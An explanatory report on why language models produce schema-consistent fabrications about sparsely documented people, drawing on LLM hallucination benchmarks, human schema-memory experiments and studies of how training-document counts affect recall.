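# Why language models invent plausible, typical details about little-documented people

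## What is a schema-consistent fabrication about a person?

A schema-consistent fabrication about a person is a false detail that fits general knowledge about similar people but that no document about the person supports. It might be the degree, employer or birthplace that someone of that description would probably have. Large language models mostly answer correctly when asked about a head of state or a film star. When asked about someone who left few written traces, a model may still produce a fluent life story, and its false parts are often typical details of this kind.

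Take an invented case. Someone asks a model about Ilona Tarcsafi, an electrical engineer, and gets this reply:

> Ilona Tarcsafi was born in Budapest, Hungary. She received a Ph.D. in electrical engineering and spent most of her career at Northfield Electric, where she worked on power transformers. She holds a patent on a fault-detecting relay and is a Senior Member of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers.

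Suppose the real Tarcsafi did work on transformers, but came from Leeds, stopped at a bachelor's degree, never joined the IEEE, worked for a rival of Northfield and holds no patent. Nothing in the reply would alert a reader to these errors, which may have different sources. Budapest could come from the Hungarian look of the name. The model could have added the doctorate and the IEEE membership because engineers with published biographies usually have them. The patent could belong to a colleague listed next to Tarcsafi in a conference programme. Northfield Electric could come from a trade directory that printed the wrong employer, in which case the model has repeated somebody else's mistake.

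In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, dated 2002. DeepSeek gave one on "algebraic methods" from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one on learning and playing games from MIT in 2007. None had the right title or the right year, 2001, but all three titles would suit a machine-learning theorist such as Kalai.

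### From training text to an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. A training program feeds the model text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of 1 in 2 and about 4.6 for 1 in 100. Kalai and colleagues say the resulting base model approximates the distribution of its training text. In that text, a place name very often follows "was born in". A model learns this pattern from many biographies, whether or not it has learned any particular engineer's birthplace.

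Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes the contents as statistical associations between a subject, a property and a value, and counts a fact as learned if someone can recover it by questioning the model. The weights hold these associations rather than a separate file on each person, and the associations vary in strength. A birthplace repeated on thousands of pages leaves a strong association, while one mentioned once, in a local obituary, may leave almost none.

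In post-training, developers train the base model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions, refuses some requests and sometimes abstains, meaning it replies "I don't know" or leaves a detail out. This stage teaches the model comparatively little about obscure engineers. It affects fabrication mostly by influencing whether the model guesses, and the incentives are mixed. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so a model can score higher by guessing.

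Many deployed systems also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the prompt. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured how supplied text and parametric memory compete. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave these people the names of 995 public figures, and told three current models to label occupation, age and country from the text alone. When the text contradicted the facts about the public figure, no model chose the public figure's attribute. When the text didn't mention the attributes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on all three, while GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for invented names.

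So a supplied document helps prevent fabrication only of the details it mentions. If a model could retrieve only a conference programme and a trade directory, it could still invent most of Tarcsafi's biography. In *HALOGEN*, a benchmark of false model output, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) likewise say that retrieval may help with rare facts in general, but not when the document store lacks the information.

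### The terms

Most papers call false output "hallucination", but they define the word differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent papers define it as confident incorrectness. Definitions of "confabulation" also vary. The same paper uses it only for errors that no rewording of the question corrects, whereas *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) uses it for any fluent, confident invention that fills a gap. A *fabrication*, more narrowly, is a specific false statement that a model presents as fact without a source for it. One example is "Tarcsafi was born in Budapest". "Tarcsafi may have been Hungarian" is not a fabrication because it is openly a guess, and the line about Northfield Electric is not one because it had a source, though a bad one.

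A *schema* is general knowledge of how things of a kind usually go. The review *To update or to create?* describes it as a scaffold that people form from repeated experience. For example, academics can anticipate the course of a research talk because they have sat through so many. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, brought the idea into artificial intelligence and credited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett with the tradition behind it. Minsky proposed that a mind or a machine meets a new situation with a "frame", a structure of slots already filled with default values. Better information easily displaces these defaults, but until it arrives, the frame holds many details that nothing in the situation warrants. When such a detail ends up in a report of what happened, it is called a *schema intrusion*. Nobody writes frames into a language model, so the comparison concerns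 only the model's behaviour and leaves open what its weights contain.

A schema concerns lives, while a *genre template* consists of the usual slots, and their usual contents, in a kind of document such as an obituary, a crime report or a faculty page. Hyland and Tse, in *‘She has received many honours’*, coded 600 of the short author biographies that accompany journal articles and found that seven slots covered everything in them: employment, education, research interests, publications, community service, achievements and personal data. The emphasis varied by discipline. Almost all the electrical engineers gave a birthplace, and they typically listed their degrees with institution and year. Applied linguists focused on their research interests, and philosophers on their publications.

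In Tarcsafi's case, the schema and the template explain different details. Knowledge of careers makes a doctorate likely, while the template for an engineer's biography includes a birthplace in the first sentence, so a model that has begun that sentence has to name some town.

A *sparsely documented person* is a real person about whom the training text contains few or no documents. Experimenters often use invented names instead, so they can be confident that the model has no facts to recall. Invented names are an imperfect substitute, because a real obscure person usually leaves some trace in the training text, and that trace can lead the model to associate the name with the wrong things.

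### Where a false detail comes from

A *default detail* is a detail the model would give for almost anyone of the same description. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because London often follows "was born in", whatever the name. Defaults are sometimes right. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examined cases in which models had apparently recalled personal data, and roughly half of the few successes were common email domains such as Hotmail, which are easy to guess.

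A *name-cued detail* is a detail that a model infers from the sound or origin of a person's name. An early sign of this appears in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), where BERT had to complete a sentence about Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace. Its five most likely answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is correct, but it tied with Rome for first place, which looks more like a guess from his Italian name than knowledge of Conti.

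Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, tested this suspicion. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The researchers then removed the questions BERT could have answered from the name alone. One filter dropped questions where the name literally contained the answer, and a second dropped those whose answer came up when they asked BERT in which language "Jean" or "Marais" is a common name. The second filter alone eliminated 58% of the questions about native language. Over the whole benchmark, the smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% correct to 20.2%, though most of that drop came from the literal matches. BERT is small by present standards, but newer models infer at least as much from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity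 from Individual Records*, reports up to 84.7% accuracy in matching American voters' self-reported race, against 68.2% for a standard method that combines surname and address.

A *borrowed detail* is a true detail about another person or a related topic that the model attaches to the wrong person. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 unsupported labels to ordinary people with famous names, and 354 of those labels were true of the celebrity. The borrowing depended on the full name. Sharing only a first name or surname produced no borrowing, and a name one letter away from the celebrity's produced it in about 1% of cases.

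The origin of a false statement is rarely clear from a single sentence, but asking the same question with a different name can reveal it. The table shows what should happen to each detail about Tarcsafi when only the name changes.

| Origin | Example | New name, also Hungarian | New name, Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ph.D., IEEE membership | Stays | Stays |
| Name-cued | Budapest | Stays, or moves to another Hungarian city | Moves to Nigeria |
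| Borrowed | A colleague's patent | Disappears | Disappears |
| False source (no fabrication) | Northfield Electric | Disappears | Disappears |

The false claims in the last two rows behave alike, and we can distinguish them only by searching the training text. It contains the false claim about Tarcsafi's employer, but for the patent it contains only a true claim about somebody else. Kalai and colleagues describe the copying of errors with the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out". This copying needs separate treatment because a cleaner corpus would prevent it, whereas they show that a model trained on error-free text would still produce falsehoods.

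An earlier classification, by Saynova and colleagues, separates exact recall from "heuristics", which include both the London kind of answer and the name-cued kind, and from guesswork, where the answer changes when the question is reworded. It has no category for borrowing. The study focused mainly on correct answers. It examined 1,209 correct completions by the model GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts. Of these, 510 probably rested on heuristics, and 365 concerned subjects too little known for the model to have memorised. The processes that produce fabrications therefore also produce true statements when the guess happens to be right.

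Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by what the training text contained. In a Type A error, the text contained the correct fact but the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the text contained an incorrect fact, or one that the model took out of context. In Type C, the text contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, and the model over-generalised. A wrong answer can be both Type A and Type B, as when a corpus contains accurate reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii alongside conspiracy sites that say he was born in Kenya.

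HALOGEN classifies errors by whether the truth was available, whereas default, name-cued and borrowed describe where the false value came from, so a schema-consistent fabrication need not be Type C. A model can fill a slot with a default even when the true value was in its training data, because it failed to retrieve that value. Something like this may have happened with US senators. Ravichander and colleagues analysed 500 cases in which models named the wrong college for a senator, and for the Llama models the right one was commonly present in C4, a public web corpus that stood in for their undisclosed training data. Even for people as well known as senators, then, a fact can be in the corpus but missing from parametric memory. The borrowed patent would probably count as Type B, because it is a true statement taken out of context, and the directory's error is clearly Type B.

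### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that the less a model has learned about a person, the more the person's category determines its answer. Let q(v | n, c) be the probability that a model gives the value v (such as Budapest) for a person with name n in category c. As the number of documents about the person falls toward zero, this probability should approach q(v | c), the probability of v among the model's answers for the whole category. If the name suggests an origin, the category includes that origin, so "engineer" becomes "Hungarian engineer".

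Some writers already assume something close to this. Staufer notes, citing earlier work, that models often group rarely represented people into clusters with little variety, which makes it harder to recover anything unique about them. *FAME* (2025), a dataset of fictional actors and film directors, takes each birthplace, award and hobby from outside lists to keep the model that wrote the biographies from drifting towards stereotypical values. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how far the model would have drifted.

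Three observations would support the hypothesis. Different names with the same description should get the same answers, or the same spread of answers. The details should be typical of the category, so that invented engineers hold engineering doctorates from well-known universities. The model should also fill in the details that the genre usually includes, even when the question did not ask for them. For example, it should give a birthplace more often for an invented electrical engineer than for an invented philosopher. These patterns should weaken as documentation grows. If a model gave well-documented engineers the same stock career, that would suggest a general habit with no special link to gaps in its knowledge.

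Details peculiar to one other person would count against the hypothesis, because they would come from a specific individual rather than from a schema. The celebrity occupations GPT-5.6 Luna gave are an example. Refusals would also count against it, since they leave the slot empty. When Wang and Song presented invented names alone and told the models not to guess, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognise 5% of them, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20%. Current models therefore mostly decline under strict instructions, and the hypothesis can describe only the cases in which they answer.

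Random values would also be evidence against the hypothesis, but only for attributes that have a typical value. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. This scatter is not evidence against the hypothesis, because machine-learning researchers have no typical birthday, and answers based on the category would be scattered too. Birthplaces, degrees and awards make a fairer test because some are more typical of machine-learning researchers than others.

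## How does human memory fill gaps with typical details?

People also report typical details that they never saw or read. In a memory experiment, the researcher controls what participants see, so any detail they add must come from elsewhere, usually from general knowledge. It is harder to tell whether that knowledge altered the memory or only guided a guess.

### Stories, rooms and routines

In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American legend in which a young man joins a war party, decides that the warriors are ghosts, and dies at home at the next sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth. Each participant read the story twice, wrote it out about 15 minutes later, and wrote it out again after days, months or even years. Brewer and Nakamura (1984) note in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* that errors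 in Bartlett's experiments tended to make the material more meaningful and more conventional. One reader, for example, changed "paddling a canoe" to "rowing a boat".

Bartlett reported few counts, and his participants may not have tried hard to be exact. Gauld and Stephenson repeated the experiment in 1967 and found that strict instructions to be accurate reduced the number of changes. Some of Bartlett's examples may therefore reflect loose retelling more than a failure of memory.

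Brewer and Nakamura find two theories of recall in Bartlett's book. In the pure version, an experience changes a schema (a general idea of a kind of thing) and leaves no trace (a record of that particular event). Someone who visits an office updates their schema for offices, and later uses it to work out what the room must have contained. This explains why people recall filing cabinets that weren't there, but not how anyone recalls that the typewriter was an Underwood. In the partial version, people combine the schema with whatever trace survives. Bartlett's results required the partial version, because one or two striking details often stayed the same through every retelling.

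The office example comes from *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (Brewer and Treyens, 1981). In the experiment, participants waited for about 30 seconds in what they took to be a graduate student's office, on the pretext that the apparatus wasn't ready. The experimenters then led them to another room and asked what they had seen. Of the 30 who wrote down everything they could remember, 29 listed the desk and the chair, but only eight listed the skull on display. Nine listed books, although the office contained none.

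Other participants rated whether they had seen specific objects, such as a typewriter. Among objects that were not in the room, ratings were higher for those that a separate group more strongly expected to find in an office. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* argues that this correlation must come from the participants' office schema, since they had never seen the objects. In written recall, however, hardly anyone mentioned that the room had a ceiling. Brewer and Treyens explained that people in conversation don't tell a listener what is completely obvious. The details people add are thus probably typical ones that still seem worth mentioning.

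Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, studied schemas for routines, which they called scripts. To check that people share these scripts, they first asked 33 Stanford undergraduates to list what people do at a restaurant. Only four of the 730 actions were listed by just one student. The researchers then wrote stories of about eight lines, each using some of the roughly 20 actions in a routine such as visiting a doctor. Eighteen students read 18 of these stories, did something else for 20 minutes, and then wrote down each story when they heard its title.

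The instructions asked students to recall the stories accurately, and in the exact words where possible. Even so, 19% of the actions they recalled were typical of the routine but absent from the story. These additions were twice as common as all other additions combined. The share rose to 31% when students had read two stories about the same kind of routine, such as a visit to a doctor and one to a dentist, and was 28% with three.

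Half an hour after reading, 45 other students took a recognition test in which they rated each statement from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). When they had read one story per routine, they gave average ratings of 5.46 to actions they had read, 3.91 to unstated actions from the routine, and 1.71 to false statements that did not follow from it. The students confidently rejected most false statements but were close to undecided about the unstated typical actions.

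### Memory for people

Biographies are more complicated because a reader may know something about the individual as well as about people of that type. Sulin and Dooling (1974) used this in *Intrusion of a Thematic Idea in Retention of Prose*. Their participants read a short passage about a wild, stubborn girl whose parents eventually hire a private teacher. Some read that she was Carol Harris, an invented name, and others that she was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. The passages were otherwise identical and did not mention blindness.

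A week later, participants in the Keller group often falsely recognised a sentence saying that the girl was blind. The usually quoted figures are 50% for the Keller group and 5% for the Harris group. The blindness is what this report calls a borrowed detail, because it is true of one particular woman and very unusual among difficult children, although the result is often cited as a schema effect. The experiment is therefore closer to Wang and Song's test of celebrity names than to the case of an obscure engineer credited with an invented doctorate. The Harris group is a better comparison for that engineer, and its members rarely accepted the sentence, presumably because nothing about a difficult child suggests blindness.

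Owens, Bower and Black (1979) studied something closer to the typical case by using an invented character. Before reading a story about a woman's ordinary activities, some students read three lines saying that she might be pregnant and mentioning a professor. These students assumed an affair, although the lines would also have suited a happily married woman who had to cancel a television interview with a professor. They later remembered her activities in ways that fitted the affair, adding details from a stock plot that the story had not mentioned.

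In Snyder and Uranowitz's *Reconstructing the Past* (1978), students read a long account of the life of a woman called Betty K., from her birth to her choice of profession. Only after reading it did some learn that she was now living as a lesbian, and others that she was living as a heterosexual. In a later multiple-choice test on her life, students tended to choose wrong answers that agreed with what they had learned. For example, the account said that Betty went out on dates in high school but had no steady boyfriend. Students told she was a lesbian could misremember that she never dated, while those told she was heterosexual could misremember that she had a steady boyfriend.

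Real stereotypes are awkward to study because they differ in content and emotional force. Mayer and Bower avoided this problem by teaching people a new stereotype. Participants sorted 60 descriptions of individuals into members and non-members of a group defined by a personality prototype. Each description contained some cues for membership and some against. Participants learned to sort very well, but they greatly overestimated how often the group's typical traits had appeared among non-members. A second study found that memories of individuals were biased towards the prototype. A newly learned category can therefore affect what people report about its members, even without years of social prejudice.

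### Changed memories or biased guesses

Bellezza and Bower replied to Snyder and Uranowitz in *Person Stereotypes and Memory for People* (1981), arguing that the label had affected the students' guesses but not their memories. A student who has forgotten whether Betty dated in high school must still choose an answer, and may reasonably choose the one that fits the label. When they separated accuracy from bias, they found that the label affected only bias.

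A simple calculation shows how this separation works. Suppose students judging statements about Betty remember the answer to half of them and guess the rest. For statements that fit a label, they guess "true" 30% of the time without the label and 70% with it. They will then accept 65% of the true statements without the label (50% from memory plus 30% of the remaining half) and 85% with it. They will accept 15% of the false statements without the label and 35% with it. The label raises both acceptance rates by 20 points, but the gap between them stays at 50 points, the share of answers the students remember. If the label had overwritten memories, the gap would have shrunk.

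The same subtraction changes the results for routines. Bower and colleagues found that people recalled actions typical of a routine better than irrelevant ones. In a 1980 study that *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* discusses, Graesser and colleagues used the rate of false additions to estimate how much correct recall came from general knowledge. After subtracting that estimate, they found the opposite, that people had kept less of the typical material. A correct answer is weak evidence of memory when someone who had never read the story would have given it too. The same problem arises with the correct completions that GPT-2 XL probably produced using heuristics.

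Guessing explains multiple-choice answers better than it explains free recall. Participants in the office study did not have to list books, although some may have added likely objects to be helpful. People also seem to fill gaps with knowledge they gain after reading. Dooling and Christiaansen (1977) had participants read about Carol Harris and told them a week later, just before the test, that she was really Helen Keller. Many then accepted sentences about Keller that they had not read. The information came too late to affect their reading, so they must have used it afterwards.

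A schema helps people retain true details only if they have it before they take in the material. In several experiments, participants heard a deliberately obscure passage, and those given a clarifying title or picture beforehand recalled far more than those given it afterwards. Brewer and Nakamura point out that both groups could have used the title to make inferences or search their memories at the test, so the advantage must lie in what the early group stored. A label given afterwards can still lead people to add false details, even though it can't restore true details they failed to take in.

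Bower and colleagues compared two explanations of their results, which differ in when the reader fills the gaps. In the "Full Copy" explanation, a reader stores the whole routine for each story, fills in unmentioned actions with default values, and marks which actions the text stated. As the marks fade, stated and unstated actions become hard to tell apart. In the "Partial Copy" explanation, the reader stores only the stated actions and works out the others when a question comes up. Reading also leaves the general routine more active in memory, and people can mistake this activity for a memory of the text.

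The results for stories about doctors and dentists favour Partial Copy. If readers stored a separate complete copy of each visit, a story about the dentist should not have affected memory for the doctor, but it did. In one example, the unstated action was a nurse checking the patient's blood pressure and weight, and the matching action in the dentist story was a hygienist X-raying the patient's teeth. The two actions have little in common except their place in the routine. Yet for items of this kind, average ratings rose from 2.73 when students had read one story to 4.73 when they had read two or three. The researchers warned that these comparisons were not balanced across materials and adopted Partial Copy only tentatively.

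The experiments favour the view that people add many false details when they answer, and that the original memory trace is weak or missing but not rewritten. They don't rule out changes to the trace itself. A listener can't tell which has happened, but the difference matters for preventing false details. Letting people leave a question blank can remove guesses, as strict instructions did in Gauld and Stephenson's version of Bartlett's experiment, but it would do much less to remove a false detail that the person sincerely remembers.

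### Details that survive

In *Is memory schematic?*, Alba and Hasher (1983) concluded from the evidence that memories are far richer and more detailed than schema theory implies. They assembled a standard version of the theory from four processes. A person selects part of what comes in, keeps its meaning but not the wording, adds relevant prior knowledge, and merges everything into a single representation. If memory worked only this way, people would lose most specific details and be unable to tell what they had added.

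The results from Bower and colleagues are consistent with this objection. Their students produced two to three times as many stated actions as unstated ones, after 20 minutes and 18 similar stories. Some details that people fail to recall are also still in memory. Anderson and Pichert (1978) had people recall a description of a house from the viewpoint of either a burglar or a home buyer. When participants switched viewpoint and tried again, they recalled some details they had omitted the first time.

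People often remember unusual details best. They look longer at objects that don't belong in a scene, and Bower and colleagues found that readers remembered interruptions that mattered to a character's goal better than routine actions. Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, proposed that a person stores a pointer to the general script and a separate tag for each action that is not typical of it. Typical actions then need no record of their own, because the script can regenerate them, but it will also regenerate typical actions that never took place.

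People can also recall expected details well, in this case because they can infer them. Quent (2022) tested this with a virtual kitchen, in which a kettle might stand on the counter (expected), on a table (neither expected nor surprising) or on top of a rubbish bin (unexpected). People remembered locations best when they were highly expected or highly unexpected, and worst when they were neither.

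Even when surprise helps people remember something, they can still get parts of it wrong. *Out of place out of mind* reports experiments in which participants saw familiar kitchen objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool. Participants recalled the misplaced objects more often than objects in their normal places, but when they put the misplaced objects back into the scene, they tended to place them where they belonged. Similarly, an acquaintance might remember an engineer because of an unusual career but misremember the engineer as having the usual degree.

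People rely more on schemas as time passes. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, summarise the theory that people store both "verbatim" traces of surface details and "gist" traces of meaning. When the verbatim traces are weak, people rebuild the experience from gist and prior knowledge. This is also a common explanation of why people falsely remember a word that was missing from a list but related to the words on it. Several studies have found more schema-based errors after longer delays, for both stories and pictures. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* describes the end point, where the whole trace has gone and people answer from general knowledge alone.

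### How much weight a faint memory deserves

Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991), in *Categories and Particulars*, gave a formula for the stages in between. In their experiments, people saw a dot inside a circle and then marked its position in an empty circle. They tended to place it too close to the middle of the quadrant it had been in, and more so when another task had made the memory less precise. The formula applies to anything a person can estimate on a scale:

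estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × category mean

w = category variance / (category variance + trace variance)

The trace is the value the person remembers, and its variance measures how unreliable that memory is. The category variance measures how much members of the category differ. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value is from the mean.

Suppose someone vaguely remembers that an engineer was born around 1950, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and knows that engineers of this kind were born around 1970, with a standard deviation of 5 years. The category variance is 25 and the trace variance is 100, so the weight on the memory trace is w = 25 / 125 = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × 1950 + 0.8 × 1970 = 1966, which is closer to the category average because the category information is more precise.

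This value of w minimizes the average squared error. If the trace is unreliable but not systematically wrong, noise in the trace adds w² × trace variance to that error, and real differences between engineers add (1 − w)² × category variance. A larger w increases the first term and reduces the second, and setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the formula above. In the example, the sum is 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20, so the typical error is about 4.5 years. It would be 10 years using the trace alone and 5 using the category alone.

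The next table keeps the remembered year at 1950 and lets the trace become less reliable.

| Standard deviation of the trace | w | Estimated birth year | Typical error across the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.80 | 1954 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 1960 | 3.5 years |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 1966 | 4.5 years |
| 20 years | 0.06 | 1969 | 4.9 years |
| No trace left | 0 | 1970 | 5 years |

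As the trace fades, the estimate moves towards 1970, as it does for every other engineer in the category. With w = 0.2, the estimates for a large group of engineers would have a standard deviation of 2.2 years, compared with 5 years for their real birth years, so the engineers would be remembered as more alike than they are. The trace itself need not be distorted, because the bias enters when the person combines it with the category. The model therefore resembles Bellezza and Bower's guessing account, but it is more exact and has people rely on the category by degrees.

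Using the category makes answers more accurate on average but less accurate for unusual people. If the engineer was born in 1950, someone who follows the formula will typically be wrong by about 16 years, compared with about 10 for someone who relies on the trace alone. The formula does better than the trace for anyone born within about 12 years of 1970, which covers nearly 99% of the category if birth years follow a normal distribution. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) make a related criticism of false-memory experiments, in which researchers often remove the item people most expect, such as the books from an office. This can make prior knowledge look mostly harmful, although in an ordinary office a person who filled the gap with books would usually be right.

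Birthplaces and degrees have no mean, so the formula does not apply to them directly, but the same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose an acquaintance of Ilona Tarcsafi, the invented engineer from Leeds, believes that 30% of engineers with Hungarian names come from Budapest and 1% from Leeds. Without any memory of Tarcsafi, Budapest is 30 times as likely. If the acquaintance's memory favours Leeds by 60 to 1, Leeds is still the better answer, by 2 to 1. If the memory fades until it favours Leeds by only 15 to 1, Budapest becomes the better answer, also by 2 to 1. A birth year drifts gradually towards the typical value as memory fades, but a birthplace switches all at once, while the acquaintance still has some memory of the right town. When no memory is left, the probabilities are those of the category. The hypothesis about language models predicts the same limit for a person with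 no documents.

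## How often must a person appear in the training text to be known?

In the formula for human memory, the category counts for more as the memory trace becomes less reliable. For a language model, the closest thing to a trace that researchers can count is the number of documents that state a fact. The number required varies. Larger models need fewer documents, and several differently worded accounts help more than many copies of one. Each fact also needs its own support, so a model may have learned an engineer's employer but not their birthplace.

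### Counting documents and page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. (The long tail is the many people and facts that each appear rarely.) For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by running entity linking, which identifies the person, place or thing a phrase refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. They compared the counts with models' answers to trivia questions. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

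These counts overstate the evidence. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Counting mentions of the subject alone predicted accuracy less well. Where fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, accuracy did not rise with the number of documents about the subject. A hundred articles on Ilona Tarcsafi's transformers would probably not teach a model where Tarcsafi was born.

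People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The second time, they first deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell markedly on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had also done badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop.

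Many developers keep their training text private, so others can't count the documents that mention a person. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views instead. Their benchmark, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Almost all the improvement from larger models was on questions about popular subjects.

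Even 15% may overstate what the models had learned. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly depended on popularity, and Mallen and colleagues concluded that models often guessed these answers from the name. A fair test therefore needs a no-knowledge baseline, which is the best score someone could get knowing how common each answer is in the population but nothing about the individual.

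Instead of single questions, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for whole biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split the replies into short statements and checked each one against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of ChatGPT's statements. The share fell from 80% for the people who appeared most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, did better overall at 71.5%, but its score also fell, by half, for the rarest people.

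Statements late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies begin with commonly mentioned facts, such as nationality, and that early errors lead to later ones. The scores leave out the 14% of requests that ChatGPT declined. Some of the drop in accuracy for rarer people may also come from the method, because obscure people tend to have shorter Wikipedia pages, and a true statement that the page omits can count as unsupported. But everyone in the sample had a page, and accuracy would probably be even lower for people without one.

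### Where newer models stand

Models from 2025 and 2026 show the same pattern, with higher accuracy. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. For 345 of the questions, the model had to give a computer scientist's research field and name one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. The table shows how recognition rose with the researcher's citation count.

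| Citations | Researchers | Average recognition across 140 models | Researchers whom most models recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 36 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% | 10% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% | 69% |

These averages mix strong and weak models, so they understate how well the strongest do. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions at the second-hardest level. At the hardest level, about half the questions concerned researchers with a median of 325 citations, and the best models scored 22–28%. Li attributes part of those scores to lucky or partly informed guesses.

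The improvement has come mainly from larger models. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to overall accuracy. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. A model can also score lower without having learned less. Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, probably because the later version refused more often.

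Citations and a related measure of academic output explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Researchers connected with very popular software, or with software that had its own Wikipedia page, reached at least 86% recognition whatever their citation count. Li thinks this is because tutorials, blog posts and documentation repeat their names far more often than academic papers do, although the study didn't measure that text directly.

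In Li's questions about institutions and places, fame helped with some facts more than others. For obscure subjects, models did only 4 percentage points better at giving the name than at giving the founding year. For prominent ones, the difference was about 25 points, with 73% correct on names and 47% on years. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. The same probably holds for people, since most pages about an actor mention films and few mention a university.

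Results for longer answers vary more. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 for factuality on popular rivers, disasters and cars, and 0.50–0.63 on rare ones. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B also wrote much less accurate biographies of rarely mentioned people than of frequently mentioned ones.

GPT-5.4 is an exception. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped subjects by the number of statements about them in the Wikidata database. It measured precision, the share of a model's statements that were correct, and recall, the share of known facts that the model gave.

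| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 69% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| 20–49 | 64% | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| 50 or more | 62% | 47% | 48% | 47% |

As subjects became more popular, DeepSeek V3.2 gave more of the known facts and a smaller share of its claims were wrong. GPT-5.4 also gave more of the known facts about the most popular subjects, but a larger share of its claims were wrong. A model's precision therefore depends on how readily it makes claims as well as on how much it has learned. A cautious model can write a short and fairly accurate account of an obscure person, while a less cautious model writes a longer account with more errors.

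### When several people have the same name

These tests assume that a name identifies one person or thing. In *LongTailQA*, Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found that 8–30% of the long-tail questions in popular benchmarks, including PopQA, used names that were not unique. Suppose a benchmark asks for Ilona Tarcsafi's occupation and expects "engineer", but a better-known violinist has the same name. A model that answers "violinist" may have recalled a true fact but will get no credit. When Xion and colleagues specified which subject each question meant, accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Some of the apparent ignorance about rare subjects was therefore due to ambiguous questions, although extra identifying details can also make an answer easier to guess.

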